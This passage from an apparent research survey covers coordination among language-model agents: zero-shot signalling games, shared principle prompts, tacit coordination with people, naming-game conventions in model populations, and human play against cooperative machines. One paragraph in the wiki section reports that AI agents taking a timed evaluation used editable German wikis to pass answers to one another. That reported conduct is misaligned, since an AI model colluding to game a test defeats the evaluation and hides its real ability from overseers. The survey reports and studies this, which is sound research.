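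The fixed settings were random, so many people had a partner whose announced behaviour didn't suit them. They might have enjoyed a well-chosen rule more. People also rated the agent higher when they thought it had kept to its settings. For ratings of effectiveness and enjoyment, this mattered more when people had chosen the settings themselves.

In three kitchens, people tended to encourage one job and discourage the other, although different settings scored as well or better. McDonald and Gonzalez take this as some evidence that people will give up points for predictability. But a partner who sticks to one job also makes it clear that the other job is the player's, and few players could have known after three games which settings scored best.

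## Language-model agents that must coordinate without an agreed convention

Nearly all the agents described so far practised their game before being tested with strangers. A language model can start from a written description of the rules, which gives both partners the same words. Strangers in other-play do not have these shared words. Two language models that have never played together could agree on a code if both associated "cat", "dog", "on" and "off" with the same one.

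In *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026) built two kinds of agent to test whether this works. A *text agent* receives the rules, its role and the history of the game, and chooses one move at a time. A *code agent* receives the rules once and writes a program for both roles, so researchers can pair the Alice from one program with the Bob from another. In the prompts, the researchers told both kinds of agent that they would play with independently built partners and should aim to score well with them.

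The nine games are small enough to show why a pair failed:

- *Signalling.* One game is Cat and Dog. Two others stretch it over ten rounds, with coloured levers in place of the animals and shapes in place of the light. In Tiny Hanabi and a variant of it, the first player's move can tell the second which card the first is holding.
- *Taking turns.* In Narrow Tunnel, two agents must swap ends of a passage with room for only one in the middle. In Brittle Bridge, both must cross a bridge that collapses if they are on it together for more than one turn.
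- *Matching.* In Permuted Levers, two agents try to pull the same one of five equal levers over ten rounds, and each sees different numbers on them. In the Matrix Game, one picks a row and the other a column of a grid with many equally good cells.

The five models that wrote code were Grok 4.1 Fast, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.2. To limit costs, only Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.2 played all nine games as text agents, each with a copy of itself. Most tests that paired text agents from different models used Cat and Dog.

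### Two "natural" codes for one light

In Cat and Dog, Alice can secure 5 points by removing the wall or try for 10 by signaling with the light. Text agents built on different models averaged well below 5, and their written reasoning shows how they scored so low.

In one game, Gemini 3 Pro played Alice and GPT-5.2 played Bob. Gemini noted that signalling was risky because nothing favoured one code over the other. It called the 5 points from the wall "very safe", but decided that 10 would be much better and that a rational partner would probably try for 10 too. It reasoned that a lit lamp should mean a cat, since an action usually goes with the first option. GPT-5.2 saw the light and concluded that it naturally meant a dog, because a light is like a warning. It did not consider stopping for half a point. The two codes are opposites, so the pair loses 10 points whenever both players follow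 them.

Signalling pays only if the partners very probably share a code, and Gemini had just written that it had no reason to expect this.

Gemini 3 Pro at least used its code consistently, so it scored well with copies of itself. Other models had no consistent code. Hayler and colleagues put each model in the same position 100 times and counted its choices. As Alice, Grok 4.1 Fast, Ministral-14B and Qwen3-Max-Thinking turned the light on no matter which animal they saw. Bob learns nothing from a light that is always on, so if he guesses, he will be right half the time and the pair will average 0. Grok's results with its own copies fit this, with an average of −0.75 and a failure in 53 per cent of games. This probably happens because the model sees only one animal in each game, so it can treat "on" as the natural signal for that animal without working out what it would have done with the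 other.

Two much smaller models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, found the cautious solution. They removed the wall when playing Alice, and when playing Bob they stopped if they saw only a signal.

### Playing with an identical copy

GPT-5.2 also removed the wall in about 75 per cent of cases. Hayler and colleagues then added to the prompt that the model's partner was an identical instance of the same model. A model that consistently treats one code as the natural choice could use this information to earn 10 points every time, since its copy would treat the same code as natural.

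GPT-5.2 now removed the wall in only about 5 per cent of cases and otherwise turned the light on, whichever animal it saw. Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think had removed the wall more than 95 per cent of the time, but this fell to around 50 per cent when they saw a dog. As Bob, models guessed more often and stopped less often. The models acted as if they shared a code with their copies when they had none.

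Hayler and colleagues suggest two possible causes, which Cat and Dog can't distinguish. The models may reason poorly about what a partner believes, or they may fail to notice that nobody has established a convention.

### Alphabetical order as a meeting point

Code agents often looked for an objective rule, most commonly alphabetical order. "Cat" comes before "dog", so a program can pair the cat with the first signal and the dog with the second. But the models ordered the signals differently. Some listed "on" before "off", while others treated the light as a binary digit, with off as 0 and on as 1, which reverses the pairing.

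The ten-round game produced three incompatible programs. The rules mentioned blue and red levers, and square and circle signals, in that order. Grok 4.1 Fast followed the order of the text, so a square meant blue. Gemini 3 Pro sorted the words alphabetically, so a circle meant blue. DeepSeek V3.2 had Alice reveal the correct lever in round one, and afterwards a square meant "same as last time" and a circle meant "changed". Grok's and Gemini's programs each scored a perfect 100 when paired with themselves, but they would get every round wrong and score −100 if paired with each other.

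Alphabetical order also depends on the language. In German, *Hund* (dog) comes before *Katze* (cat). If two agents both pair the first animal with "on", the one reading English will mean a cat and the one reading German will mean a dog. This could easily happen to agents using the same website in different languages. Hayler and colleagues did not test such a mixed pair, but when they gave text agents the whole game in German, several changed their behaviour although the payoffs were the same. Qwen3-14B, for example, more often ended the game for 1 point. Renaming the signals "red light" and "blue light" made the GPT models remove the wall more often and the two cautious small models remove it less often.

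In Narrow Tunnel, the arbitrary choice is which agent goes first. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote a program in which the agent heading right waits, while GPT-5.2 wrote one in which that agent goes first. When the two programs are paired, both agents wait if Claude's is heading right, and both advance and block each other if GPT's is.

### When word meanings help

Language can also supply shared conventions. In Tiny Hanabi, the first player holds card 1 or card 2 and plays A, B or C. The second player sees this choice before moving. If both play B, they earn 8 points whatever the cards. To earn 10 every time, they need a code in which the first player's move signals the card. In the variant, A for card 1 and C for card 2 works exactly as well as the reverse, so a method that ignores labels would play B and earn 8. The code agents mostly matched the first letter to the first number, and pairs of different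 models averaged 9.53 points.

In the original game, the payoffs are lopsided and only the reverse code, A for card 2 and C for card 1, always earns 10. Conventional methods for zero-shot coordination solve this game because its best solution is unique, but some language models preferred to match letters and numbers in order. Claude Opus 4.5 chose A for card 1 and B for card 2, calculated an average of 9, and called the code natural. Different models playing together averaged 6.48, about 1.5 points less than the safe option, although the same habit had gained about 1.5 points over that option in the variant.

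| Code agents' average score | One program with itself | Two programs by the same model | Programs by different models | Safe option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat and Dog | 9.75 | 2.41 | −0.51 | 5 |
| Ten-round version | 96.3 | 76.2 | 25.5 | 50 |
| Tiny Hanabi | 9.48 | 7.40 | 6.48 | 8 |
| Tiny Hanabi variant | 9.87 | 9.53 | 9.53 | 8 |

Hayler and colleagues built another game, in which the wording and the payoffs favor different levers. One lever is worth the most, 1.01 points, while another is marked with a big red arrow. Players could coordinate on either. Claude Opus 4.5 chose by the wording in all six of its runs, Gemini 3 Pro reliably chose by the payoff, and the other models alternated.

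Text agents did best in Hint-Guess, a game in which players can interpret hints as they would in ordinary conversation. Each player holds cards marked with a number and a letter. The hinter knows which of the guesser's cards is the target and shows one card from their own hand. Suppose the guesser holds 1A and 2B, and the hinter holds 1A and 3C. A hinter who wanted the guesser to pick 1A would show 1A, so showing 3C must mean 2B. People make this inference easily and average about 0.75 out of 1 in the game. Text agents matched that score and used the same kinds of hint.

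Code agents did poorly in Hint-Guess because they sorted the cards and invented numbering schemes. A text agent occasionally did the same. In one game the target was 1C, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed its own 1C. Grok 4.1 Fast noticed that this was the second card in Claude's hand when sorted, so it picked the second card in its own sorted hand, 2A.

Knowing real conventions can also cause trouble when an agent wrongly assumes that its partner is following them. In a small version of Hanabi with three colours, three ranks and one life, Gemini 3 Pro gave a rank hint to point out a red 1 that was ready to play. The hint also touched a useless yellow 1, which an earlier hint had already identified as a 1. Experienced players follow the principle that every hinted card should eventually be playable. GPT-5.2 assumed that Gemini was following it, played the older card, the yellow 1, and lost the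 game with a score of zero.

### A shared text of principles

Designers who want their agents to work with strangers could agree on a few sentences to put in every agent's prompt. Hayler and colleagues call such a text a coordination-friendly definition. It contains general advice and doesn't mention any particular game, so it serves the same purpose as the shared training method in other-play.

Their hand-written version tells the agent to avoid any action that assumes an arbitrary convention. It also tells the agent to check whether another signalling code would work as well as the one it has in mind, and whether the two players could swap the roles it assigns them. Since most behaviour relies on some convention, the agent must also judge whether a convention is arbitrary or essential.

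Text agents then removed the wall in Cat and Dog every time. Across the nine games, the failure rate fell in six for Grok 4.1 Fast and in five for GPT-5.2:

| Share of games failed with a copy | Grok 4.1 Fast | With principles | GPT-5.2 | With principles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat and Dog | 53% | 0% | 9% | 0% |
| Ten-round version | 4% | 0% | 16% | 0% |
| Ten-round version, hidden wiring | 8% | 4% | 14% | 2% |
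| Tiny Hanabi | 23% | 5% | 10% | 18% |
| Tiny Hanabi variant | 21% | 3% | 20% | 13% |
| Brittle Bridge | 14% | 30% | 10% | 10% |
| Narrow Tunnel | 0% | 0% | 2% | 2% |
| Matrix Game | 34% | 3% | 22% | 16% |
| Permuted Levers | 2% | 2% | 2% | 2% |

In the version with hidden wiring, Alice presses buttons without knowing which signal each one sends. Some changes in the table are tiny. The games with several turns had only 50 trials each, so 4 per cent is two trials.

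Failure rates can also hide how severe the failures were. In Brittle Bridge, a collapse costs 1,000 points, and any score of −20 or below counts as a failure. Without the principles, Grok averaged about −150, which is consistent with seven collapses in 50 games. With them, it failed more often but averaged −16, so the bridge cannot have collapsed. The extra failures were stalemates in which each agent waited for the other to go first. Advice against assigning roles arbitrarily prevents collapses here, but it doesn't settle which agent should cross first.

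The principles did less for code agents. In Cat and Dog, scores for programs written by different models rose from −0.51 to 4.46, and in the red arrow game all the models now chose the lever with the highest reward. Most other games showed no clear gain, and in the Tiny Hanabi variant the average score fell from 9.53 to 7.10 because the principles discouraged the alphabetical convention that every model already shared.

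Both partners had the text in these tests. If only one has it, the benefit depends on that partner's role. In Cat and Dog, an Alice who follows the principles still earns 5 with any Bob who looks at the animal, but a Bob who follows them can only stop and earn 0.5 when Alice signals.

### A text found by trial and error

Hayler and colleagues also used an automated search to find a better text. GPT-5.4 proposed small changes to the text, such as adding, removing or rewording a sentence. Grok 4.1 Fast wrote programs for Cat and Dog and Brittle Bridge, and a second step revised each program until it complied with the proposed text. The search kept the texts whose programs worked best with one another.

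The winning text is a single sentence, about two-thirds shorter than the hand-written one. It instructs the agent to prefer actions that make sense under several interpretations a partner might have, and to avoid actions that work only if the partner guesses one unstated reason. As a text agent, Grok did better with this sentence than with the hand-written text, although the search had used only code agents. The sentence also brought modest gains when programs by different models played together, but not when the programs came from the same model. Neither text raised scores in the small Hanabi game.

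Showing examples is a simpler alternative. In one test, Grok 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.2 played Cat and Dog in every combination after seeing example solutions to three of the other games in their prompts. The average score across the twelve pairings of different models rose from 2.9 with no help to 4.8 with examples. With the hand-written principles, every pairing scored exactly 5, while some pairs that had seen the examples still lost 10 points in a game. Each pairing played only five games, so the benefit of examples is very uncertain.

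### What caution costs

In the ten-round game, partners can work out a code during play. Alice sends a square in round one, and Bob, who doesn't know what it means, stops for 0.5 points. He then learns which lever was right, and therefore what a square means. The pair can earn 10 points in each of the remaining nine rounds, for a total of 0.5 + 9 × 10 = 90.5. Gemini 3 Pro wrote a program that does this in the version with hidden wiring.

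Agents that had read the principles almost always gave up points to reveal the lever in every round, rather than try to coordinate without revealing it, and collected the safe total of 50. Before reading the principles, Grok 4.1 Fast had averaged 95.8 with copies of itself, so it lost nearly half its points. GPT-5.2 had averaged 82.7. Both changes appear as improvements in the failure table because a game fails only if it scores below the safe total.

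The wording of the text probably contributes to this excessive caution. The question there is whether an equivalent code could replace the current one, and the answer is still yes after several successful rounds, even though the partners then have every reason to keep their code. Hayler and colleagues point out that off-belief learning would have the same problem because it treats all of a partner's past actions as random. They prefer excessive caution to relying on codes that can fail catastrophically. That is reasonable for a single meeting, but the lost points add up for partners who meet repeatedly.

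### More reasoning and newer models

Hayler and colleagues varied how much reasoning the models could do before answering and found that more reasoning did not reliably help, even though the argument for removing the wall takes only a few lines. GPT-5 mini's score fell from 3.23 points with low effort to 0.86 with high effort, because its longer reasoning more often led it to conclude wrongly that a shared convention existed. Grok 4.1 Fast showed no clear trend.

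Three newer models removed the wall more often when they reasoned more, but to very different degrees:

| How often Alice removed the wall | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6% | 6% | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0% | 13% | 74% |
| Grok 4.5 | 26% | 46% | 49% |

GPT-5.6 Sol is more capable than GPT-5.2, which had removed the wall about 75 per cent of the time. General ability evidently does not ensure caution with a stranger. The shared text was more dependable than extra reasoning, and GPT-5 mini scored between 4.47 and 4.92 with that text at every level of reasoning effort.

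### Naming the same city, or a different one

Cat and Dog has a penalty for a wrong guess and a safe option. Many coordination problems have neither, and language models appear to do much better in those. In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) asked people and 16 models open questions, such as naming a letter or a city. Some had to match a partner of their own kind, some had to differ from the partner, and some only had to give a valid answer.

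When trying to match, copies of the same model gave the same answer 72 per cent of the time, compared with 31 per cent for people. When trying to differ, copies still gave the same answer 27 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent for people. Pairs of different models gave the same answer less often than copies in every condition, but still more often than people. In their written reasoning, the models often described the right strategy for differing, which is to pick something obscure, but two copies tend to think of the same obscure thing. The models differed more often when they first wrote a long list of answers and then chose one at random.

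This helps explain the trouble in Narrow Tunnel and Brittle Bridge, where the partners must do different things. Similar agents have difficulty taking turns, although they can meet easily.

Ballestero and colleagues also told some models that their partner was an identical copy. The models often mentioned this in their reasoning, but their answers barely changed, whereas the same information greatly changed GPT-5.2's play in Cat and Dog. This may be because a model that names the most obvious city is already doing what works with a copy, while GPT-5.2 had mostly been playing safe and now had a reason to stop.

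Models from different companies coordinate less reliably. In an informal test, *Can LLMs coordinate?*, five of them tried to match one another's answers to 75 short prompts. All five answered "Paris" for a European capital and "pond" for a minor lake, but they agreed less on open-ended prompts. GPT-5 did best, matching an average of 1.84 of the other four models. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, ran 25 models through 38 standard games and found that they coordinated at similar rates, between 62 and 85 per cent. But when they could gain by not cooperating, their cooperation rates ranged from 1.5 to 71.5 per cent. Skill at coordinating is therefore a poor guide to whether a model will treat its partner well.

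### Saturday night, Florida and money

Models that agree with one another may still disagree with people. In *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) gave models the questions that Nicholas Bardsley and colleagues had put to about 50 people in each of two cities, Amsterdam and Nottingham. Each question lists a few options, and partners who choose the same one win points. The main comparison used seven open models from the Llama, Qwen and GPT-oss families, with the options shuffled to prevent agreement based on order.

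The score measures how often two randomly chosen players agree. If *m* options are available and *n*ⱼ of the *n* players choose option *j*, it is

*m* × Σ *n*ⱼ(*n*ⱼ − 1) / [*n*(*n* − 1)]

If eight of ten players choose one of five options and the other two both choose a second option, the score is 5 × (56 + 2)/90, or about 3.2. Random choice gives about 1, and full agreement gives 5.

The models agreed much more than people when they were only asked to pick something. When they were asked to coordinate, people caught up in Amsterdam and did clearly better in Nottingham. Three of the Nottingham questions show why:

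| Options | Most people chose | Models mostly chose |
|---|---|---|
| Friday lunchtime, Monday morning, Saturday night, Sunday night, Wednesday evening | Saturday night | One of two answers |
| Colorado, Florida, Louisiana, Nevada, Ontario | Florida | Whichever came first in the list |
| Win champagne, chocolate, money, nothing, a trophy | Money | Chocolate |

People relied on what everyone around them knows and likes, while the models relied on the structure of the list, such as its order or middle item. Given the years 1978, 1979, 1980, 1981 and 2000, people mostly chose 2000 when they had to guess a partner's answer, but many models chose 1979 because it is the only prime number in the list.

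A hint in the prompt could help the models agree with each other without making their choices more like people's. When Aharon and colleagues recommended choosing the option most unlike the others, the models settled on Ontario, the only option outside the United States, and scored 2.86. People scored 2.88 on the same question by choosing Florida. Coordination within each group was about equally good, but a person paired with a model would usually have failed to match. On the question about prizes, the same hint led the models to choose "win nothing".

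The models did better when told that they and their partner were both from Nottingham. They chose Saturday night almost every time, and their average score on the Nottingham questions rose above the human average. This did not help with Florida, which people probably chose because it is famous. Thinking too much about local culture could also hurt coordination. With high reasoning effort, GPT-oss-120B often chose 1978, the year Nottingham Forest won the football league. More reasoning generally did not improve coordination here either, and long deliberations often ended with the model picking the first option.

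Aharon and colleagues also mixed recorded human answers with those of GPT-oss-120B. When the task was to coordinate, the mixed group scored lower than people alone, by 0.54 in Amsterdam and 0.87 in Nottingham. The prompt about a shared home town reduced the losses to 0.09 and 0.49. The advice to pick the odd one out removed the loss in Amsterdam but increased it to 1.04 in Nottingham.

A less artificial test used records of 65 hikers who had gone missing. Models saw a map centred on the starting point of the search and had to predict where rescuers found the hiker. Prompts about landmarks and how lost people behave barely helped overall, and the best one reduced the average error by 11 metres. In the 36 cases where GPT-5.5 judged that the hiker had ended up near a salient feature, such as a trail junction or a shoreline, the same prompt reduced the average error from 2,580 metres to 2,410.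 But GPT-5.5 made that judgement from maps showing where the hiker was found, so a search team could not know in advance whether its case was one of these.

Aharon and colleagues' last game, the Bargaining Table, adds a conflict of interest. Two players see discs scattered on a board and separately assign each one to themselves or to the other. If they agree, the chosen player gets the disc's value, and if they disagree, both lose a fifth of it. The obvious focal point is to give each disc to the nearer player. Playing against recorded choices by students, GPT-oss-120B behaved much like a program that follows this rule. It averaged 28.5 points and the human 32.0, compared with 23.8 and 27.6 when two humans played each other. Against the same human choices, a program that claimed every disc for itself scored 37.5 and the human −11.1. The program did well because people conceded enough discs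 to make up for its penalties.

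## Conventions that form in groups of language models

Two language models that meet once may fail to coordinate because each picks a different sensible code. Agents that meet repeatedly can settle on a shared code through practice. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, tested whether groups of models do this with nobody in charge, and how easily a few agents can change the result. *Science Advances* published the study in 2025.

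### The naming game

Their experiment uses the naming game, a standard model of how a group comes to share a word. The main version has 24 copies of one model and ten letters to choose from:

1. The program picks two agents at random.
2. Each agent receives the rules, the letters in shuffled order, and a record of its last five pairings, with both players' choices and the points.
3. Both agents name a letter at the same time.
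4. If the letters match, each agent gains 100 points. If not, each loses 50.
5. Both agents add the result to their records, drop the oldest entry if the record is full, and return to the group.

An agent that matches with probability *p* earns 100*p* − 50(1 − *p*) = 150*p* − 50 points on average. Choosing randomly among ten letters gives *p* = 1/10 and an average loss of 35 points, while each agent in a group that shares one letter earns 100 points every time. There is no separate reward for agreement across the group, and the prompt describes only a game between two players.

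Groups of all four models reached full agreement. Llama 3, Llama 3.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so by population round 15, and Llama 2 took longer. In the team's later papers, a population round has as many pairings as there are agents, so 15 rounds would be about 30 turns per agent. Llama 3 agents also agreed in groups of 200 and with all 26 letters available.

When Llama 3.1 agents had only two letters to choose from, they at first repeated their letter after 99.4 per cent of matches and switched after 97.3 per cent of misses. Two agents don't get stuck both switching letters and missing again, because each usually has a different partner next.

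Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, object that the models may be reproducing what they have read about such games. They described the game to 14 models, and most recognised it as a coordination game and knew that repeating a successful choice works well. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, answer that the models they asked all assumed a single partner. In a group, agents that stuck with the letter from their first match would stay divided, because different pairs match on different letters. This is a good reply about how the group reaches agreement, but textbook knowledge may still shape the individual choices.

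### A bias that no member shows alone

With an empty memory, Llama 3.1 chose M over Q 5,079 times in 10,000, which is consistent with no preference. Yet all 40 of its groups settled on M. The preference appears once agents have something to remember. The table compares how Flint Ashery and colleagues found the model choosing on its third turn after mirror-image histories, in which M and Q swap places:

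| What the agent remembers | Chooses M when X is M | Chooses Q when X is Q |
|---|---|---|
| Two misses, and the last partner chose X | 84.8% | 45.1% |
| A miss, then a match on X | 100% | 99.6% |
| A match on the other letter, then a partner who chose X | 93.6% | 84.1% |
| Two matches on X | 99.9% | 98.9% |

A model that treated the letters alike would have equal numbers in each row. The tested model chooses M 56.3 per cent of the time, averaged over the eight histories. More agents then see M and match on it, which makes M more likely on the following turns.

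Llama 3 groups also chose M in all 40 runs, and Llama 2 groups chose it in 36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet groups chose M in 26 of 40, which is weak evidence of bias, because a fair coin would give a split at least that uneven about 8 per cent of the time.

In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) extended the test to eleven pairs of words and four models. They recorded each model's choice probabilities for every possible memory and used those probabilities to simulate large groups. Interaction between agents sometimes strengthened an individual preference and sometimes reversed it. For example, a single Llama 3.1 agent preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more favoured "gay".

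Larger groups were also more consistent. As GPT-4o groups grew, the share of groups that settled on "African" over "White" rose from 62.6 per cent to 100 per cent. At 62.6 per cent, two separate groups would share a convention with probability 0.626² + 0.374² = 0.53, hardly better than chance. At 100 per cent, members of different groups could match the first time they met. A designer could not predict this by testing one agent with an empty memory.

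### Overturning an established name

To see how firmly a convention holds, Flint Ashery and colleagues filled every agent's memory with successful matches on one letter. They then introduced a *committed minority*, agents that always choose the other letter whatever happens. They looked for the smallest number that brought the whole group over, in most cases within 30 population rounds:

| Model | Group size | Needed to overturn M | Needed to overturn Q |
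|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 48 | 6 (13%) | 1 (2%) |
| Llama 3.1 | 24 | 10 (42%) | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 (21%) | 5 (21%) |
| Llama 2 | 24 | 16 (67%) | 11 (46%) |

Llama 3.1 groups abandoned Q without any pressure to change. In Llama 2 groups, the agents opposing M had to make up two-thirds of the group to overturn it. This comparison is rough, because the Llama 3 agents remembered only three pairings and their experiment had three runs per condition instead of ten.

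A small minority can win even when every other agent responds sensibly to what it has seen. Suppose each ordinary agent in a very large group chooses whichever letter most of its last five partners chose, and 20 per cent of the group is committed to the rival letter. At first, the chance that at least three of an agent's last five partners were committed is

10 × 0.2³ × 0.8² + 5 × 0.2⁴ × 0.8 + 0.2⁵ = 0.058

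So 5.8 per cent of ordinary agents switch. The rival's share of all choices rises to 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.058 = 24.6 per cent, which makes more agents switch:

| Ordinary agents choosing the rival letter | 15% committed | 20% committed |
|---|---|---|
| After the first update | 2.7% | 5.8% |
| Second | 3.9% | 10.0% |
| Third | 4.6% | 13.7% |
| Fourth | 5.0% | 17.6% |
| Eventually | 5.6% | 100% |

The tipping point for this rule is about 17 per cent. Real models are less neutral between options, which is why their thresholds can differ so much between M and Q, but the rule is a fair first approximation. *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus* (Mehdizadeh and Hilbert, 2026) found that agents running on Gemini 2.0 Flash chose more as if they were predicting their partners from recent behaviour than repeating whatever had brought the highest reward.

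How hard a convention is to replace can also depend on the alternative. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect tipping*, measured the share of committed agents needed to replace one word with another, for every pairing of eight emotion words. In groups of a DeepSeek model, 3 per cent was enough for one replacement, but the reverse took more than 63 per cent. When a direct change was hard, first moving the group to a third word sometimes reduced the total number of committed agents needed, though fewer than one in ten such detours did so.

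These groups are easy to steer, but the experiments do not show that anyone can exploit them. Agents earn the same for matching on either letter, and the committed agents gain nothing at the others' expense. In a group of 24 with five committed agents, an ordinary agent that keeps the old letter, as all the other ordinary agents do, earns (18 × 100 − 5 × 50)/23, or about 67 points per pairing. If the whole group switches, everyone earns 100, so rigidity would lower everyone's score here. Sellers whose convention was a price, or drivers whose convention was a speed, might have good reason to resist a change, but no version of the naming game tests whether such a group would.

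### Who meets whom, and how much they remember

In the basic game, any agent can be paired with any other. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert instead gave each of 16 agents three fixed neighbours and let only neighbours play each other. They used ten letters and the same payoffs, 100 points for a match and minus 50 for a mismatch. Four of their eight networks were decentralised, with short paths between any two agents. The other four, which they call centralised, had longer paths and often tight clusters. Agents remembered their last 2, 5 or 10 pairings. They ran each combination of network and memory length 18 times, for a total of 432 runs of 1,600 pairings each.

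| Network | Memory | Pairings until the group settled | Matches at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decentralised | 2 | 419 | 99.6% |
| Decentralised | 10 | 615 | 85.2% |
| Centralised | 2 | 926 | 94.2% |
| Centralised | 10 | 190 | 89.1% |

A group counts as settled when the number of letters in use has stopped falling, even if several survive. The centralised groups with long memories settled fastest because each cluster quickly fixed on its own letter and kept it. Most pairings still succeeded, since most neighbours belonged to the same cluster. Agents that linked separate parts of a network matched less often because their neighbours disagreed. Longer memory lowered their match rate further because they kept the conflicting evidence.

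Short memories and a decentralised network worked best for producing a standard shared by the whole group. The full runs used only Gemini. Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o-mini picked the same letter as Gemini in about 95 per cent of 240 sampled positions, but neither was tested in whole groups.

Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026), in *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, simulated up to 100,000 agents choosing between two words. Sparse networks usually slowed agreement, by up to twelve times, but occasionally allowed it in groups that otherwise failed to agree. Large groups of Llama 3.1 agents never agreed on "young" or "old" when any two agents could meet, but always agreed when each agent had four fixed neighbours. They failed again when the neighbours kept changing, so agreement depended on repeated contact between the same agents.

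The position of committed agents mattered even more than their number. In a network of 10,000 agents where a few had many more connections than the rest, the median share of committed agents needed to overturn a convention was 3 per cent when they held the best-connected positions, 16 per cent when their positions were random, and 35 per cent when they had the fewest connections. These medians pool four models and eleven word pairs, whose individual thresholds vary widely.

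### A newcomer from another group

None of these naming-game experiments moved an agent from a group with one convention to a group with another. The simple rule above suggests that a newcomer that remembers five matches on its old letter would fail to match three times, lose 150 points, and then switch. Each member of the group would see one odd choice among its last five and keep its convention. If the newcomer never switched, it would act as a committed minority of one, which was enough to overturn the convention Q among 48 Llama 3 agents.

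Records of AI agents on a public wiki provide some evidence from outside the laboratory. In May and June 2026, agents taking a timed test in OpenAI's evaluation system discovered that a few small German wikis accepted their edits, and used the wikis to pass answers to one another. *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild* (De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia, 2026) studied 1,201 usernames from this episode. It looked at cases where an agent had earlier used one wording and then wrote on a page where most people's edits favored the other.

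Those earlier editors were also agents. The newcomer adopted the page's usual form 77 per cent of the time for near-synonyms such as "relay" and "bridge", and about half the time for number formats, capitalisation and names coined on the wiki. Each page became consistent, but the pages differed from one another, much like the clusters in the network experiment. The logs don't record what each agent read, so copying can only be inferred from what was visible on the page.

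*GlossoGen* (2026) reports that new agents could learn languages that a group of agents had invented, and that some models too weak to invent such a language could still learn one.

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, mixed people with language-model agents, which arrived with different habits. Over 40 rounds, random pairs described the same abstract shape and saw how similar their descriptions were. People tended towards comparisons such as a sitting rabbit, while the agents listed triangles and squares. The average similarity of the final descriptions depended on the share of agents:

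| Share of agents | Change from an all-human group | Whose descriptions prevailed |
|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | +8.0% | People's |
| 33.3% | −23.1% | Neither side fully adapted |
| 50% | −14.5% | Neither side fully adapted |
| 75% | about +4% | The agents' |

The smallest share was only three agents, so the finding that a few agents adapt to people is tentative. Chen and colleagues also changed the agents' instructions in the 33.3 per cent condition. Telling agents to keep their own wording reduced agreement by a further 9.6 per cent, while telling them to adopt their partners' wording had no significant effect.

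## How people treat a machine they expect to cooperate

In nearly all the games so far, the players won or lost together, so a partner who could predict an agent's move had no reason to exploit this. *On the Complexity of Learning to Cooperate* (Loftin, Bandyopadhyay and Çelikok, 2024) describes two small games that show when a partner does have a reason.

The first is a common-payoff game, so a player can raise its own score only by raising its partner's. Two players each choose A or B. Both get 2 points if they both choose A, 1 if they both choose B, and 0 otherwise. Suppose an agent always chooses B, a poor habit because both players could score more with A. A partner who foresees this will also choose B, and both will get 1 point instead of 0.

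The second is the prisoner's dilemma, a mixed-motive game. The agent's points come first:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Agent defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Both players do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. But the partner gets one more point by defecting, whatever the agent does. A partner who is sure that the agent will cooperate can defect and get 3 points, while the agent gets none.

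### Two agents that are equally predictable

In a ten-round version of the game, one agent might always cooperate, while another might play tit-for-tat, cooperating in the first round and then copying its partner's previous move. Tit-for-tat won a tournament of programs that Robert Axelrod organised in the 1980s (von Schenk, Klockmann and Köbis, 2023, *Social Preferences Toward Humans and Machines*). A partner who knows either agent's rule can work out all of its moves in advance.

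| What the partner does | Partner's and agent's points, if the agent always cooperates | Partner's and agent's points, if the agent plays tit-for-tat |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperates in every round | 20, 20 | 20, 20 |
| Defects in every round | 30, 0 | 12, 9 |
| Defects only in the last round | 21, 18 | 21, 18 |

A partner who always defects earns 10 points more than one who cooperates when playing the first agent, but 8 points less when playing the second. Predictability alone therefore doesn't make an agent exploitable. The first agent is exploitable because it cooperates whatever its partner does, just as a driverless car brakes for anyone who steps in front of it.

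Tit-for-tat has two limits. A partner who knows which round is the last gains a point by defecting in it, because nobody can respond afterward. The same applies when two players meet only once, because their only round is also the last.

The partner must also understand that its own moves affect the agent's. Loftin and colleagues consider learners that try to keep their *regret* low, which is how much more they would have earned by playing the best single action every round against the moves the other player actually made. If such a learner cooperates with tit-for-tat for ten rounds, it gets 20 points and calculates that constant defection would have earned 30. This calculation treats the other player's ten cooperative moves as fixed, but tit-for-tat would have stopped cooperating after the first defection. Mutual defection is the only outcome of this game in which neither player has any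 regret.

Loftin and colleagues also describe agents that follow a convention conditionally. The agents first signal their preferences through an agreed sequence of moves, then play the solution the convention prescribes for those preferences. Each agent tracks its regret and, if that passes a set limit, abandons the convention for a learning rule that protects its own score. This limits how much the agent can lose to a partner who only pretends to follow the convention, and partners who do follow it can still rely on the agent.

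### Playing GPT-5.2 repeatedly

In *Playing Against the Machine*, Anwar and Georgalos (2026) had people play a repeated game with a language model that cooperated conditionally. Each player earned 30 points if both cooperated and 17 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned 37 and the cooperator 0. After every round, the game continued with probability 0.8, so it lasted five rounds on average and nobody knew which round would be the last.

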